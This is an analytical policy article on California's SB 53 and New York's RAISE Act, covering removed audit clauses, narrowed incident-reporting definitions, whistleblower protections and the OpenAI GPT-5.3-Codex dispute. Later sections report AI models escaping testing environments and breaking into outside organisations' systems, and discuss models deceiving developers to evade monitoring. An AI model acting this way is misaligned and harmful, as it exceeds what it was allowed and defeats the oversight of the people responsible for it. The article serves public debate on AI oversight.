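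A common standard is easier to defend in Washington, but the removal of SB 53 from President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as burdensome, while the published version did not. Trump signed the order on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so the finished agreement in New York cannot explain the omission.

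It is also unclear how much safety a matching law adds. A company that sells the same model in both states already has to publish its framework under SB 53, and publishing it again under New York law gives the public no new information. New York adds a second Attorney General who can sue, an office with its own funding, and faster reports. These additions are useful, but they are departures from California's law.

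The less cheerful account is that SB 53 became the most a governor would accept. New York was a good place to test this, because its legislature had already passed a stronger bill by a wide margin. That bill lost its release ban, its duty to put safeguards in place and its power to seek an injunction when Hochul brought the text into line with California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer themselves say that many people saw this as a concession to the technology industry. SB 53 helped anyone seeking such a concession, because Hochul could offer a law that another Democratic governor had just signed and safety groups had praised.

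This does not prove that New York lost its release ban because of SB 53. Hochul might have insisted on removing the ban regardless, or vetoed the bill, as she had vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements in December 2023 after waiting six months. Without California's text to fall back on, legislators might have ended up with less. Still, the outcome offers little encouragement to supporters who hoped that each state would build on the last one. California's law did act as a ceiling in New York on what a company must do to make its models safe, though it was closer to a starting point for what a company must report.

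Lawyers who advise companies on the law tend to stress the second part. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the law diverges from SB 53 in "a few important ways", and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of its provisions a marked departure. The office's power to make rules could widen the gap. However, the legislature described that power in terms of reporting and publication, so the office could ask a company for more information about a dangerous model but not forbid its release.

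### When the law takes effect

The original act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it as in force from 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, so New York nominally had a version of SB 1047's release ban for eight days. The amendments repealed the ban and moved the act's effective date to 1 January 2027. The office must publish yearly reports on incidents, without company names, from the start of 2028.

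The law could still change before it has been tested in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that Trump's order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override state ones. In February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission had the authority to do this. They thought any such change was most likely to come from Congress, although two attempts there had failed in 2025.

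New York has prepared for a milder outcome. Like California, it may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule, provided companies send the state copies of their reports. That option does not cover safety frameworks, so a company that wanted to stop publishing one would need Congress, a court or the New York legislature to remove the requirement.

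## Whether disclosure without audits verifies anything

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither law requires anyone outside the company to check that they do. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added yearly outside audits to SB 53, but legislators removed them before Newsom signed the bill. His experts had called their approach "trust but verify", so critics asked how the finished law verified anything. The bill's supporters answered that the state could punish false statements and that employees could report broken promises. Two episodes in 2026 tested that claim.

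### The audit clause and its removal

On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added text that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, and would have listed any passages too unclear to assess for compliance.

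A company with a weak but precise framework could have passed the audit every year, because the audit would not have tested whether its models were safe. The check on unclear passages was still valuable. The Attorney General might have been unable to act against a company whose promises were too vague to break, but the auditor would have had to record that the promises were unclear.

Auditors could have demanded every document the developer had produced to comply with the law, and anything else they reasonably needed. The developer would have kept the full report for five years. The Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary, exempt from the state's public records law, and the public would have learned the results from a yearly report that named no company. The auditors also might not have been independent, because only a few companies would have needed these audits and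 a firm that offended one of them could have lost much of its business. The maximum penalty for an auditor who broke the rules was $10,000.

The committee compared a system without audits to a teacher letting students grade their own exams. Critics of SB 1047 had already objected that AI auditing was too young a field, and the committee answered this objection by delaying audits until 2030. It argued that governments should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not, and that four years would give auditors time to prepare. This plan is sensible, since few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire them. But the delay also meant that no audit would take place in the law's first four years, when legislators hoped to learn most from it.

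The audit clause lasted about six weeks. Transformer reported in early September that legislators had removed it the week before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September analysis that the audit requirement had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation.

### Fewer incidents to report

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The table compares the committee's July text with the law.

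| Event | 16 July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission | Report every case | Report only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Report | Report |
| The developer loses control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Report only if it causes death or bodily injury |
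| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Report every case | Report only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaches one of the danger thresholds in the developer's framework | Report | No report |

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model matters before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, told the newspaper that theft of the weights should be "a huge, huge red flag". Under the signed law, a developer need not tell the state about a theft until someone has been killed or injured as a result,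 when the warning is of little use for prevention.

Some narrowing was reasonable. The governor's experts had advised the state to begin with a short list of harms, and the July text might have required a report whenever an employee opened the wrong file. But legislators could have screened out trivial cases without requiring an injury first. New York's June 2025 text did this by covering only events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, and California used a similar test for deception.

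The threshold rule would have mattered most for unreleased models. Companies often announce which danger thresholds a model has reached when they launch it. While a model is still used only internally, the confidential summaries that large developers send to OES may now be the state's only way to learn that it has reached a threshold.

Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anybody has suffered harm. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) left it off the list of reportable incidents in a summary of the new law. The legislature described a broader purpose in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It called timely reporting essential for telling public authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", and few emerging risks begin with a reportable injury.

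### Who could catch a broken promise

Once SB 53 no longer required audits, Transformer wrote that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify". It expected that catching a company violating its own framework would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The San Francisco Public Press asked whether the law's principle was now just "trust", and pointed to the redaction rules, which let a company black out trade secrets and security details in its framework if it describes and justifies the omissions. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full text, but SB 53 gives the state no such right. Companies must keep the redacted material for five years, so the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

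Anthropic took the opposite view in its letter supporting SB 53. It wrote that the bill's disclosure requirements implement "trust but verify", and that companies would be publicly accountable for their commitments or face financial penalties. On this argument, publication is a form of verification because it gives outsiders something to check. Woodside repeated the experts' argument that disclosure produces evidence for later rules.

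The ban on false statements strengthens this argument. Suppose a large developer skips a safety test that its framework promises. Its report on the model must summarise the steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can admit that it skipped the test, which is evidence that it broke the law, or mislead readers and break the law again.

Even if the law penalizes companies for lying, someone still has to detect the lie. A careful reader can find contradictions between published documents, but checking whether a document matches what the company did requires someone who can see its work, which without auditors usually means an employee.

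The July text of SB 53 protected a wide range of whistleblowers, including contractors, freelancers, board members and outside firms that assess catastrophic risk for a developer. The signed law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted in September that this leaves out auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) if they work for outside firms. The omission is odd because the law relies on outsiders to check companies' claims. A developer must disclose how far it involved third parties in its assessments, but the law does not protect those third parties if they report that they think the published account is false.

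Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the sponsors, defended the limits in a December 2025 article by the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that the companies feared for their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets would be stronger if the law protected leaks to the press. SB 53 protects only reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so an engineer can make one without revealing a trade secret to a competitor.

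The newspaper also criticised the law for protecting employees only after harm has occurred, or if they can predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That reading seems mistaken. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an employee in a covered job needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's disclosure rules. Neither requires an injury. The newspaper may have confused the definition of an incident, which helps determine whose job is covered, with what those employees may report.

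A member of the safety staff who discovers a skipped test can therefore go to the Attorney General the same day, which is the best answer to the critics. An employee may watch the company make the decision, while an auditor visits once a year and sees what the company shows. But employees, unlike auditors, don't have to report what they find.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had registered its support for the bill, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop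 them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model did not combine the two. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

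The episode supports the case for disclosure up to a point. Within days of the release, outsiders had compared OpenAI's promise with its conduct and identified a possible breach. They could do this because OpenAI had published documents describing both. OpenAI had published its framework before SB 53 required it to, but the law made the dispute about whether the company owed the state a penalty rather than about its reputation.

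After that, outsiders had nothing more to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked the ability. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove a violation. An independent examiner with access to the tests and the experts' reasoning could have said more.

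The July audit clause was unusually well suited to the other half of the dispute, because it required auditors to look for promises too unclear to enforce. Under SB 53 as signed, which omitted the clause, OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the document that accompanied the model. If companies can routinely do that, their frameworks will bind them only loosely. But even if the audit clause had survived, no auditor would have had to examine OpenAI's framework until 2030.

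A court might also have to separate false statements from failure to comply with the framework. OpenAI could use the law's good-faith exemption for false statements if its reading of the framework was wrong but defensible. The committee's summary mentions no similar exemption from the duty to comply.

Nolan described public allegations rather than a formal complaint to the state. The Attorney General's office told her it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", because a company only has to choose a plan, follow it or change it, and be honest.

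The rest of the law's early record is harder to judge. The leading developers had safety policies before the law required them, so their having frameworks in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything. Incident reports and employees' reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, and the law requires no public count of either until the yearly summaries begin in January 2027.

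### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a testing environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was "in fact, secure and isolated". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states joined the demand for answers and that the breach lasted for days.

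This was close to the kind of event Wiener had warned about for two years. Whether OpenAI had to report it to California depends on the definitions in SB 53. Under the enacted text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents that involve any of their frontier models. OpenAI is plainly a frontier developer, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the model as one of the company's frontier models. The remaining question is whether the event fits any of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

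The first covers anyone accessing, modifying or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation. This event was alarming because of what the model did to another company rather than any tampering by an intruder. Even if somebody's weights were exposed, the law would require a report only if death or bodily injury resulted, and neither is known to have occurred.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The breach resembles the conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if one event could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. No account of the breach describes harm near that level. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards the $1 billion.

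Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened, since OpenAI meant the model to stay inside the testing environment and it did not. But the signed law also requires death or bodily injury for this category, so the incident does not qualify, for the same reason it did not qualify under the first.

Only the deception category leaves much room for argument, because it does not require harm. To qualify, the model must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking into an outside company's systems without permission is some evidence of increased risk. But escaping from an environment is not necessarily deception, and a lawyer for OpenAI would say that the model defeated a barrier without misleading anyone. If the model did deceive OpenAI, the company could point to the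 law's exclusion for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, though this would probably not help if the test was meant to measure some other ability.

On these facts OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also found that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The 24-hour rule did not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. No report from OpenAI to OES is publicly known. The company could have made one voluntarily, and the confidentiality rules would probably have kept it from the public.

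The July 2025 text would probably have produced a different answer. It required a report if loss of control caused damage to or loss of property, which it defined to include intangible property. Hugging Face would have had a good argument that an intrusion into its systems qualified. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill would also have given the state a better claim to a report, since both covered a model acting without a user's request if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act uses California's narrower definition, so it would not have closed the gap even if it had been in force.

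The same gap affects other companies. In July, as Engadget reported, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of testing environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. If nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive Anthropic, the company did not have to report those events to California either.

In 2026 the final bill's narrower incident definitions did more damage than the loss of the audits, which critics had concentrated on. The audits would not have begun for another four years, whereas a broader duty to report could have applied from January. OES would then have learned of the Hugging Face breach even if neither OpenAI nor its victim had publicised it.

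SB 53 may still apply to the incident through OpenAI's framework, which has to cover the risks of using models internally. If OpenAI promised particular precautions there and did not take them, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though the company did not have to report the incident. To check whether OpenAI kept its promise, someone would have to compare it with what the company's staff did before the test, as an auditor would have done.

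Wiener told Pho that the law's failure to cover the hack was a mistake and that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. The criticism is fair as far as it concerns SB 1047. But Wiener had also agreed to the September 2025 amendments that narrowed SB 53, and that November he told the San Francisco Public Press that he had no plans to update it.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a company's internal security. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following other rules. The new proposal would go beyond disclosure by requiring companies to take a specific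 precaution, but it would not by itself let outsiders see whether they had taken it.

### Audits return in 2026

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits from 2028, two years before California's discarded clause would have taken effect. The Hugging Face incident probably came too late to shape the bill. In September, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which brought independent assessment of AI into state law a year after legislators had removed it from SB 53.

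Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1405, chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had put audits into SB 53. In July 2025 the committee listed AB 1405 among several bills that either proposed AI audits or set up a framework for them. Opponents objected to those bills and to the SB 53 clause on the same ground, that the auditing profession was not ready. Either kind of law helps to answer that objection, because requiring audits gives auditors customers and a framework helps those customers identify competent auditors. If a legislature later wants to make frontier developers hire auditors, opponents will find it harder to argue that none are available.

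Legislators deleted the audits from SB 53 instead of postponing them, and set no date to reconsider, so disclosure in these laws is not clearly the first half of a plan. Wiener's remark in November 2025 also suggests that he had no second step ready. What others said that year gives some support to the idea of a plan. The committee had wanted companies to publish their frameworks immediately and submit to audits later, and Woodside expected transparency to guide future rules.

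By the end of 2026, the people behind "trust but verify" were presenting disclosure as a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". Singer had helped lead the writing of the governor's expert report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of that report's three leaders, contributed to the new one. It urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

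Ziosi and her co-authors write that the approach behind SB 53 "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". This overstates what the law as signed does. OES can read the summaries and incident reports that companies send, and the Attorney General can sue, but neither receives an independent account of what happened inside a company. Their recommendations are closer to the critics' view than the quotation suggests. Companies can't easily dismiss these recommendations as coming from opponents of the industry, because by the time the report appeared, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, had moved to OpenAI.

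SB 53 has reportedly inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York adopted California's text in place of a stronger bill, while Illinois added an audit requirement that California had rejected. A developer with customers in both Illinois and California may therefore have to publish its promises for California and let an auditor examine its practices for Illinois. If Illinois shares the auditors' findings, California's Attorney General might not have to wait for an employee to report that a company has broken its framework.
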